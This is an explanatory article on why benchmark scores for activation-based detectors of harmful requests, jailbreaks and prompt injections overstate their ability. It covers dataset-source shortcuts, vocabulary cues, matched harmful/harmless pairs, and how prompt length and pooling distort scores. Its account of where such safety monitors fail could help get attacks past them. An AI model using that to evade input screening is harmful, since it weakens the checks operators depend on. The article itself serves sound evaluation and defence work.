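# How benchmarks of activation-based safety detectors mislead: length, norm and curvature artifacts

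## How activation-based detectors work and how they are tested

An activation-based detector is a rule or classifier that labels an input to a language model as safe or unsafe, using the numbers the model computes while processing that input. The unsafe inputs are harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A harmful request is an open request for dangerous help. A jailbreak wraps such a request in role-play or other framing to get past the model's safety training. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page, email or tool output that the model handles for a user.

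The usual alternative is a guard model, a second language model that screens the text before or after the main one runs. A guard model uses extra memory and time, while an activation-based detector reuses numbers the main model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a simple detector attached to every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than a small external classifier. On a fixed set of recorded jailbreaks, such detectors were about as robust as specially trained guard classifiers.

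Many papers on these detectors report near-perfect scores. The meaning of these scores depends on how the detector works and which test prompts the researchers chose.

### From a prompt to a hidden state

Take the prompt "How do I pick a lock?" A program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here there might be seven. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use, $d$ is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information into a token's vector from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each vector on its own. Both parts add their output to a running vector:

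$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position, $\ell$ is the layer, $a$ is the attention output and $m$ is the feed-forward output. The formula leaves out the normalization steps that rescale the vectors. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) gives a version that includes them.

The vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, or activation, of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. A six-word question split into seven tokens has 224 hidden states across 32 layers, or a little over 900,000 numbers. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. In a chat system, the last token is usually a formatting marker that the software places around the user's text, and such markers can make up much of a short prompt. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant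 Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) excluded markers that were identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in one training set, because they diluted the signal.

### Turning hidden states into a score

Most detectors use a linear probe. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states, and a linear one computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ is a vector of learned weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states and the score measures how far $h$ lies along it. Logistic regression finds $w$ by adjusting the weights until the scores separate labeled safe and unsafe examples as well as possible. A cheaper method subtracts the average safe hidden state from the average unsafe one and uses the difference as $w$. Bajwa and Poesio trace linear probes to Alain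 and Bengio (2018), who trained them on the activations of image classifiers. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) applies the formula above to language-model agents, before the model has generated any output, to predict whether the agent has just met a prompt injection. Some probes replace the single weighted sum with a small neural network.

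Other detectors measure distance to a reference set. The simplest score is $\lVert h - \mu \rVert$, the distance from the hidden state to $\mu$, the average hidden state of known safe prompts. The Mahalanobis distance

$$s = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

also takes account of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much safe prompts vary in each direction, so that a deviation counts for more where safe prompts hardly vary. *TrajGuard* (2026) builds its reference regions from averages and covariances of this kind, one region for benign and one for malicious instructions. A detector can also do without averages. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, store the hidden states of labeled examples, find the $k$ stored examples nearest to a new prompt, and take as the score the fraction of those $k$ that are malicious. They do this at each of a range of layers and average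 the results.

A magnitude detector ignores direction altogether. Its score is the activation norm, the Euclidean length of the hidden-state vector:

$$s = \lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$$

The idea was used earlier in image recognition. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) proposed using the norm of a network's internal features to detect images unlike the training data. Later work often combined the norm with other measures. For example, *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) feeds the norm and three angles into one classifier.

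Trajectory detectors look at a series of values or vectors in order and score the shape of the series. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, follow the last token's hidden state up through the layers. At each layer they compute the cosine $p_\ell$ between the hidden state and a "harm direction" fitted to labeled prompts at that layer. From the series $p_1, \dots, p_L$ they take seven features, among them the mean absolute curvature

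$$\frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L-1} \lvert p_{\ell+1} - 2p_\ell + p_{\ell-1} \rvert$$

and the monotonicity, which is the share of steps on which the series rises. For the series 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 the two second differences are 0 and 0.1, so the curvature is 0.05, and the monotonicity is 1 because every step goes up.

When the series consists of whole vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with steps $v_i = x_{i+1} - x_i$, researchers commonly use two other statistics, path length and curvature. Path length is the sum of the step sizes, $\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert$. They measure curvature by the turning angle between successive steps, whose cosine is $v_i \cdot v_{i+1} / (\lVert v_i \rVert \lVert v_{i+1} \rVert)$. The series can run across layers, tokens or conversation turns. TrajGuard tracks hidden states across the tokens of the model's answer as they appear, and *PsychoPass* (2026) tracks a conversation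 from turn to turn, using vectors from separate text encoders.

### Pooling

A detector must return one number for a prompt with many tokens, so it needs a step, called pooling, that reduces many values to one. Different pooling methods can give the same prompt very different scores. For example, if a linear probe gives four tokens the scores 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1, last-token pooling returns 0.1, mean pooling returns 0.85 and maximum pooling returns 3.0.

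Researchers can score each token and pool the scores, or pool the hidden states first and score the result. For a linear probe with mean pooling, both orders give the same score, because the average of $w \cdot h_t + b$ over the tokens equals $w \cdot \bar h + b$, where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. With max pooling, the two orders can give different scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses the largest token score, $\max_t\, w \cdot h_t$. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens, which can produce a vector that matches no single token's hidden state, and notes that this method is more sensitive to outliers than the mean.

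No pooling rule is best in every setting. Last-token pooling beat the mean in three of the four combinations of model and input type that Azov and colleagues tried, while in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* the last token did best on one topic and the maximum on two others. The case for a maximum is strongest with long inputs, because averaging over thousands of harmless tokens can hide a short harmful passage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) adopts a maximum-type rule for that reason. Learned attention weights, the other common option, set off too many alarms on long inputs. The choice of pooling rule also determines how the number of tokens can affect a score.

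### The standard benchmark

Researchers test a detector on unsafe and safe prompts, but they seldom write both sets themselves. The unsafe prompts usually come from a collection made for attacking models, such as AdvBench or HarmBench, and the safe prompts from one of ordinary requests, such as Alpaca or UltraChat. The researchers pool the two sets and split them at random, often with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, and report how well the detector does on the test part.

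Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) give a small-scale example in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. For each of 55 categories of harm, they trained a probe to distinguish ten harmful questions from one dataset from ten Alpaca prompts, using an 80/10/10 split. Mean accuracy was 0.90 on the held-out test prompts, but fell to 0.65 when the unsafe prompts came from HarmBench and the safe ones from a set of school mathematics problems. A random split could not have revealed this drop, because its test prompts come from the same two collections as its training prompts.

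The usual summary of performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name refers to a graph, but counting is an easier way to define it. Pair every unsafe example with every safe one. Count the pairs in which the unsafe example has the higher score, count a tie as half, and divide by the number of pairs:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_u n_s} \sum_{i=1}^{n_u} \sum_{j=1}^{n_s} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

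where $i$ runs over the $n_u$ unsafe examples and $j$ over the $n_s$ safe ones. The result is the probability that a random unsafe example outscores a random safe one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance; below 0.5, safe examples tend to score higher. Only the order of the scores matters, so the AUROC involves no alarm threshold, though anyone who deploys the detector will have to set one. Some papers report F1 instead, which does depend on a threshold: it is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe inputs caught).

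Suppose a "detector" only counts tokens. In a tiny benchmark, the unsafe prompts have 180, 220 and 40 tokens, and the safe prompts have 12, 30 and 60. A 1 marks each unsafe-safe pair in which the unsafe prompt is longer.

| Unsafe prompt | Safe, 12 tokens | Safe, 30 tokens | Safe, 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 220 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The token counter ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, an AUROC of 8/9, or about 0.89, without access to the words in the prompts. A probe with the same AUROC on these six prompts might recognize harm, or it might only detect some trace of the token count in the hidden states. The AUROC alone is not enough to tell which.

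### What a high score leaves open

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical headline result. At each token, the method projects the hidden state of an intermediate layer onto the model's vocabulary, which gives a rough prediction of the next token, and computes the entropy of that prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The best-performing detection score on Llama-3.1-8B is the share of steps on which the entropy falls from one token to the next. It separates AdvBench's harmful prompts from WildJailbreak's benign ones with an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.000 on Qwen3-8B. Its mean AUROC across six pairings of harmful and safe datasets is 0.941 on both models.

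Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the safe prompts with benign prompts from JailbreakBench, whose style deliberately resembles that of harmful requests. The harmful datasets and the detector stayed the same, but the mean AUROC dropped to 0.348 on Llama and 0.347 on Qwen, which means the harmless prompts now tended to outscore the harmful ones. They conclude that the signal tracks the structure of a prompt and not its harmfulness. They also argue that the drop is a diagnostic more than a failure, because most benign prompts in deployment are routine requests. That is a fair point about false alarms on routine traffic, but the headline AUROC still can't be read as a measure of how well the detector recognizes harmfulness. They list prompt length among the influences on entropy and leave a comparison with a length baseline to future work.

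A high score on a benchmark of this kind may therefore reflect a difference between the two classes other than harmfulness. The collections differ in length, topic, tone, formatting and origin. Origin alone can be enough, since in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) two probes told one harmless collection from another with AUROCs of 0.792 and 0.866. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) define a "shortcut" as a cue that separates the classes because of how the attacks were constructed rather than because of their malicious content. They add that a shortcut that could explain a score does not prove that the detector ignores content, since a probe may well use both.

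Even with well-matched safe prompts, a single AUROC reveals little about which property a detector measures. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five detectors of prompt injection on the same 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts in the same template. On a Qwen model, PIShield, a linear probe on the last token, had an overall AUROC of 0.793, and Attention Tracker, which measures attention drifting away from the user's instruction, had 0.794. Gupta and Tembey then separated the attacks that the model had followed from those it had not. PIShield scored 0.637 on the successful attacks and 0.898 on the failed ones, while Attention Tracker scored 0.949 and 0.691. An operator worried about hijacked agents would have good reason to prefer Attention Tracker, despite the nearly equal overall scores.

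Misleading scores can come from a confound in the data or an artifact of the statistic. A confound is a property, such as length, that differs between the safe and unsafe examples, so a detector can score well by tracking it instead of harmfulness. Better-matched prompts remove it without any change to the detector. An artifact of the statistic comes from the formula itself and is present whatever prompts the researchers choose. Path length, for example, is a sum of non-negative distances, so adding a turn to a conversation can never lower it, even if the turn is harmless. The problem is worst when both are present. If the unsafe conversations in a benchmark have more turns than the safe ones, path length will tend to separate the classes even if it is not sensitive to harm. Matching the number of turns across the classes, or using a statistic that does not grow with the number of turns,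 would remove this effect.

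## When the detector learns which dataset a prompt came from

When a benchmark's unsafe and safe prompts come from different datasets, any feature that distinguishes the datasets, such as layout or typical length, also predicts the label. Training only adjusts the probe's weights to reproduce the labels, so it cannot favor harmfulness over these other features.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, and several of the datasets contain clues to which one a prompt came from. Mosscap consists of attempts to trick a model into revealing a password, and every prompt comes with the same system message, which gives the password as LIGHTHOUSE. Each attack in LLMail is formatted as an email with a subject line and a body. Enron, a corpus of office emails, contains only prompts labeled safe. A probe that responded to the LIGHTHOUSE message would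 correctly flag every Mosscap prompt, no matter what the attacker wrote after it.

### Why a random split hides the problem

For a prompt with hidden state $h$, the probability that it is unsafe can be broken down by dataset:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid h) = \sum_k P(\text{dataset } k \mid h)\; P(\text{unsafe} \mid h, \text{dataset } k)$$

If every dataset contains only one class, the last factor is always 0 or 1 and doesn't depend on $h$, so the best possible classifier only has to work out which dataset the prompt came from. A random split doesn't change this, because whatever identifies Mosscap in the training part also identifies it in the test part.

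Fomin's benchmark comes close to this extreme. After Fomin merged one very small dataset into Mosscap, six datasets had only malicious prompts, five had only benign ones and six had both. Based on the dataset sizes and class shares in Fomin's tables, a classifier that used only a prompt's source dataset, and predicted the more common class in that dataset, would be right on about 90% of the prompts, compared with 53% for one that labeled every prompt benign.

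Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from using the final-layer hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B. It was right 89.1% of the time, where chance is 5.6%. A collection of harmful requests is recognizable partly because its requests are harmful, so this accuracy doesn't come only from features unrelated to harm. The result shows that a probe could use dataset identity, but measuring how much its score depends on that information requires a different test.

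### Leaving out a whole dataset

In leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO), researchers train the probe on all datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. A probe trained without Mosscap prompts can't classify them by recognizing which dataset they came from. Fomin took the method from research on image and text classifiers and applied it to logistic-regression probes on four models, including two small Qwen models from Alibaba. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those from ordinary cross-validation, which randomly splits the prompts into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four.

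| Model | AUROC, random splits | AUROC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On random splits, the four probes had almost identical, near-perfect AUROCs. Under LODO, their AUROCs fell by 8 to 17 points, and the two Qwen probes were clearly worse than the others. The Llama probe's AUROC of 0.912 was still far above chance, so some of what it learned applied to unfamiliar datasets.

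The Llama probe's accuracy carried over to some unseen datasets much better than to others. On safeguard, its accuracy was 97.9% when training included other prompts from the same source and 96.7% when it did not. On jayavibhav, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. (The two figures for each dataset come from somewhat different samples of its prompts.) The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests when AdvBench was left out of training, but only 42.8% of HarmBench's when HarmBench was left out. Results also did not carry over from one model to another. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, which are hidden in tool outputs, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

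Accuracy also fell on datasets that contain both classes, such as jayavibhav, which is half malicious and half benign. The average loss across the five datasets with a real mixture of classes was 12.5 points. Within a mixed dataset, the attacks may share a style or template that the harmless prompts lack, and a probe can learn that too.

Part of the fall may also come from how Fomin computed the AUROC. The LODO figure pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes into one ranking, so a probe that gives high scores to everything distorts the ranking even if it orders its own prompts well. The probes' scores do seem to differ in scale, since the best alarm threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on jayavibhav. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole fall, however, because the AUROC under LODO ranged from 0.994 to 0.655 within individual mixed datasets.

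LODO is lenient in other respects. A dataset can be held out while a close relative stays in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, the probe's accuracy on them fell from about 70% to 45%. About a tenth of the prompts were also exact copies shared between benign datasets, so some of the "unseen" safe prompts had appeared in training.

### Pure and context-dependent shortcuts

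Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probes had learned. This network rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given token. Each feature ideally responds to one thing, such as role-play or email formatting, whereas the individual numbers in a hidden state usually respond to many unrelated things. A researcher can look up the texts that activate a feature most strongly.

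Fomin trained a probe on these features and recorded the weight $w_j$ of each feature $j$. Then Fomin retrained the probe without dataset $i$, which gave a new weight $w_j^{(-i)}$, and did this for every dataset. The retention of a feature is the smallest share of its weight that remained:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and 0.06 without the jayavibhav dataset, its retention is at most 0.03, and its predictive value came almost entirely from that dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 (28%) were shortcuts, compared with 44% on Gemma-3-27B.

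Eight of the 14 were what Fomin calls pure dataset shortcuts, which identify a collection directly, as email formatting identifies Enron. Overall, they are not much more common in malicious prompts than in benign ones. The other six were context-dependent shortcuts, which appear in many datasets and are active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. They look like real signs of an attack, but the association holds only for a particular mixture of datasets. For example, a role-play feature might predict harm as long as the training data contains role-play jailbreaks and no harmless creative writing. Checking only whether a feature is more common in attacks would not reveal these shortcuts.

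The percentages depend on the cutoffs Fomin chose. 14% of the top features count as shortcuts at a retention cutoff of 0.3, and 56% do at 0.7. The division between the two types is even less stable, since requiring a feature to be twice as common in attacks, instead of 1.5 times, leaves only one context-dependent shortcut. The count also applies to the probe on sparse features (LODO AUROC 0.838), not the probe on raw hidden states (0.912).

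Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the fall under LODO. Deleting all 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.001, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin then removed the 16 directions in the raw hidden states that best predicted the dataset. Average accuracy under LODO fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that help detect attacks, as one would expect if some datasets are recognizable by their harmful content. Fomin tested seven standard remedies in all, including reweighting the datasets and training the probe against a dataset classifier, and none improved average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

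### Two harmless collections

A more direct check is whether a detector can tell two harmless datasets apart. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that two linear harm probes on Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model, could do this. The table compares that result with how well the same probes separate JailbreakBench's harmful prompts from its matched benign ones.

| Probe | AUROC, harmful against benign | AUROC, two harmless collections |
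|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.643 | 0.866 |
| Middle layer | 0.933 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, better than it separated JailbreakBench's harmful prompts from its benign ones. If a benchmark had taken its unsafe prompts from one such collection and its safe prompts from the other, the probe could have scored well just by detecting the source. The two columns are not equally difficult tests, because JailbreakBench's benign prompts are designed to resemble the harmful ones, while two unrelated collections may differ in many ways. Even so, 0.866 is a large effect when neither collection contains harmful prompts.

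The middle-layer probe did detect harm, flagging 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts at its alarm threshold. But it too responded to the source of a prompt. Although that threshold was meant to flag 1% of a set of general instructions, the probe flagged 26% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts.

### Words and phrasing

Some of these clues are in the vocabulary. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which classify a prompt by how often its words and short phrases occur in harmful and harmless training prompts. These classifiers have no access to the language model and almost no information about word order. Across pairings of harmful and harmless datasets, their accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95, while the probes scored above 0.98. Scoring well on these benchmarks therefore hardly requires a language model's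 hidden states, although this alone does not prove that the probes were using vocabulary.

The probes did much worse on harmful prompts from new sources. For these tests, Wang and colleagues trained each probe on Alpaca and a single harmful dataset. A probe on the middle layer of Gemma-3-4B was 99.7% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sources but 38.4% accurate on AdvBench. A probe on the last layer of Gemma-3-27B was 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts and 0% accurate on HarmBench. Both new sets contain only harmful requests, so accuracy is the share of them that the probe flagged. A badly placed threshold could therefore produce a low figure even if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. The narrow training data probably matters too, since Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, flagged most of AdvBench.

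Wang and colleagues then changed the meaning of the prompts while keeping their form. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones of a similar kind and leave the grammar alone, so that a request for bomb-making instructions became a request about making bread. A detector of harm should have classified nearly all of the new prompts as harmless, but the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them, depending on the model and the dataset. Replacing the original support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network made little difference.

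GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, and the probes now correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on instructional patterns, the form that requests typically take in harmful datasets. The false alarms on the word-swapped prompts strongly support this. The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence because the paraphrased set contained no harmful requests, so a probe that treated everything in GPT-4o's style as harmless would have done just as well.

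Single words can also set off a probe. The XSTest prompts test for excessive caution, and the safe ones include questions such as how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means to stop a program. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of these safe questions.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right on at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four original datasets: Alpaca, Dolly (another set of ordinary instructions), AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers take this to mean that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to extract that understanding. However, these datasets do not include the word-swapped prompts, so the result does not establish how the models would have judged them.

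### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Word swaps can produce odd sentences, and they change the topic along with the harm. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, instead used pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing, one asking for harmful action and the other for legitimate work. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labeled each one by hand. Schwarz illustrates the distinction by contrasting the analysis of a malicious program during an authorized investigation with its adaptation for an attack. The main test set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs, and three further sets bring the total to 450.

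For each of five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Schwarz built a difference-of-averages probe from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca requests. Schwarz set each alarm threshold so that the probe caught 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests, then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to new AdvBench requests, XSTest's safe prompts and the matched pairs.

The probes' AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on AdvBench against XSTest, but only between 0.701 and 0.860 on Twin-70. They still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in Twin-70, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of the 70 on Llama-3.1-8B.

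The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. This can happen even when no single threshold works. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 7 in one pair, and 5 and 3 in another. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 5 also flags the harmless one at 7. A real detector sees one request at a time, so it has no partner to compare it with. When the threshold was chosen on some of the matched pairs and tested on the others, the average of the two error rates was still between 23% and 33%.

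Schwarz also trained logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. With thresholds set the same way, these classifiers had the opposite problem. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests in Twin-70 but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

These results complicate the finding on alarming words. Schwarz's original probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80%. The studies differ in training data, pooling and threshold, and neither isolates the reason for the gap. A probe that passes XSTest may still fail to tell legitimate work from harmful requests on the same topic, as Twin-70 shows.

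Schwarz ran the same tests on classifiers that saw only counts of words or of short strings of characters. The table gives their AUROCs alongside those for hidden states. For the last column, Schwarz trained the classifiers on part of Twin-70 and tested them on the rest.

| Input to the classifier | AdvBench against XSTest | Twin-70, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca | Twin-70, trained on matched pairs |
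|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word or character counts | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 | 0.954–0.955 |

Classifiers that saw only the text nearly solved the easy comparison but were almost useless on the matched pairs. The hidden-state probes also did much worse on the matched pairs, but they stayed well above both chance and the text classifiers. Surface wording therefore explains a good part of the near-perfect scores on broad data, though hidden states carry some information beyond it.

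The last column shows that the hidden states of the three models tested this way contain enough information to separate the matched requests when the training labels require it. Word counts did nearly as well, so the text itself also contains much of that information. Some of this is legitimate, since the requested action has to appear in the words. But the language models that wrote the pairs may also have phrased harmful and harmless requests differently, which would replace the classifiers' old shortcut with a new one. An automated judge found that the two requests had the same topic in 93% of the 450 pairs, but a similar form in only 72%.

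Schwarz also fitted two more detectors to a broader collection of about 3,000 harmful and harmless requests in 43 categories, correcting for how much hidden states vary in each direction. These detectors reached AUROCs of 0.943 to 0.974 on Twin-70 without training on any of its pairs. With thresholds set on the same collection, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in Twin-70 and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets of pairs, they caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful requests. The training data, pooling and prompt format all changed together, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. Still, the result suggests that much of the original failure came from learning harm as the difference between AdvBench and Alpaca.

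### Queries written to mislead

If probes used only surface cues, misleading cues should lower their accuracy as much as they lower that of a classifier that reads the text. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on a property unrelated to safety, the kind of outside help a query requires. Their probes predicted whether each query needs information from an external source, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change in the outside world, such as a booking. A prediction counted as correct only if all three answers were right, which random guessing would achieve one time in eight.

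The training data offered fewer topic shortcuts than the usual safety benchmark does. Half of the 1,600 training queries came in groups of eight. The queries in each group shared a scenario and covered every possible combination of answers, so within a group, knowing that a query was about travel or banking did not help to predict its label.

Choo and colleagues then assembled 220 deceptive queries, each worded to suggest a wrong answer to one of the questions. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which sounds as if the model should look up live inventory, but the number the user wants is already in the query. On ordinary test queries, the probes on Llama-3.1-8B scored 94.02% and the three text classifiers scored between 83% and 86%. On the deceptive queries, the same probes scored 60.45%, while the best text classifier, which counted words and two-word phrases, scored 38.64%. Another,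 which used sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate text encoder that represent a sentence's meaning), scored 37.27%. Probes on three other models scored between 58.18% and 62.27%.

The misleading words hurt every method, including the probes, but the probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from 8 points to almost 22. That would be hard to explain if the probes had relied on the same cues as the classifier. Hidden states can therefore give a probe more information than surface wording does, as Schwarz's matched requests also indicate for harmfulness. The comparison is limited because language models wrote and checked the deceptive queries. The text classifiers were also fairly simple, so a stronger one trained on the same data might close some of the gap.

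## How prompt length enters a detector's score

Prompt length affects the score of a detector that reads hidden states, even though the detector doesn't receive the number of tokens as an input. A maximum or an average over 500 tokens has a different distribution from one over 20, even if none of the extra tokens is related to harm. If the unsafe prompts in a benchmark are longer than the safe ones, this effect can look like detection. Even when the two classes have equal lengths, it can change how many attacks a detector misses and how many false alarms it raises.

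### Length differences in test sets

A harmful request without a jailbreak is often a single sentence. The harmful prompts in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) average 86.0 characters and the benign ones 73.8, a difference of about two words. Ranking the prompts by character count alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.654. The paper tests encoded versions of prompts, and the difference survives every encoding because longer texts produce longer codes. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets also roughly quadruples the number of tokens per character, so an encoded attack can have far more tokens than a plain safe prompt with the same character count.

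Prompts that use jailbreak templates are much longer than benign prompts. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) found that jailbreaks in one public collection averaged 3.27 times as many tokens as benign prompts, even with every input cut off at 512 tokens. Toxic chat messages were 2.29 times as long as non-toxic ones, and spam text messages were 2.34 times as long as ordinary ones. Hateful and ordinary tweets had the same average length.

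Prompt length is also a problem in neighboring fields. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model has recognized a prompt as a test. Its test prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for its everyday prompts, until the researchers resampled the everyday prompts to match. Not every benchmark is affected. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a classifier given only prompt length had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.62, so length can't explain much of the paper's detector results.

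### Maximum pooling

With maximum pooling, one high-scoring token is enough to trigger an alarm, and a longer prompt has more chances to contain one. Suppose each harmless token has a probability $p$ of exceeding the alarm threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt with $n$ tokens then triggers a false alarm with probability

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each harmless token has a probability $p$ of 0.1% of scoring above the threshold, a harmless 20-token prompt triggers a false alarm 2% of the time and a 500-token prompt 39% of the time. To keep false alarms at 1% of harmless prompts, the threshold could flag about one harmless token in 2,000 if all prompts had 20 tokens, but only one in 50,000 if they had 500. No single threshold gives both groups the same false-alarm rate.

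The same reasoning gives the AUROC of a detector that has learned nothing. Let the token scores be pure noise, with the same distribution in safe and unsafe prompts, and compare an unsafe prompt of $m$ tokens with a safe one of $n$. Each of the $m+n$ tokens is equally likely to have the highest score, so the unsafe prompt wins with probability

$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

The AUROC is 0.75 when 60-token prompts are compared with 20-token prompts, and it rises to 0.96 when the longer prompts have 500 tokens. Many readers would take a score of 0.96 to mean that the detector is good.

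Neighboring tokens tend to score alike, so 500 tokens give fewer than 500 independent chances of a high score, and length raises the maximum less than it would if token scores were independent. Adding text to the end of a prompt still can't lower the maximum, because tokens can't attend to later ones and the earlier hidden states don't change.

### Mean pooling

Averaging the token scores has the opposite effect, making chance errors more common in short prompts. If the scores in a harmless prompt are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, their mean over $n$ tokens has variance $\sigma^2/n$. With $\sigma = 1$, roughly normal scores and an alarm threshold 0.3 above the average harmless score, about 9% of 20-token prompts would exceed the threshold by chance, and practically none of the 500-token prompts would.

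On pure noise, this would still leave a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.5, because short prompts land far below the average as often as far above it. For a detector that measures distance from a reference point, the errors don't cancel in this way. An average over few tokens tends to lie farther from the reference in whatever direction, so the shorter class looks more unusual. (Averaging also changes the norm of the pooled hidden state.)

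Long prompts cause a different problem by diluting the scores of harmful tokens. Suppose a harmful passage has 10 tokens that score 5 each, while all other tokens score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 1.0 in a 50-token prompt and 0.01 in a 5,000-token prompt. Random variation in the mean shrinks only with the square root of the number of tokens, from 0.14 to 0.014. The harmful prompt goes from about seven standard deviations above the harmless average to 0.7, where it is hard to tell from noise. Dilution depends on the share of harmful tokens, not on length itself. If half of the tokens are harmful at any length, a longer prompt is easier to classify.

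### The last token

Prompt length can affect a last-token probe's score even though the probe takes no explicit sum or maximum over the prompt, because the model's attention layers combine information across tokens in a similar way. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose each of 10 harmful tokens gets ten times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they have 91% of the total weight in a 20-token prompt, but only 17% in a 500-token prompt. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since some of a model's many heads may single out the harmful passage much more sharply. The last token's hidden state also depends on its position and on the text just before it, such as a template's closing instructions.

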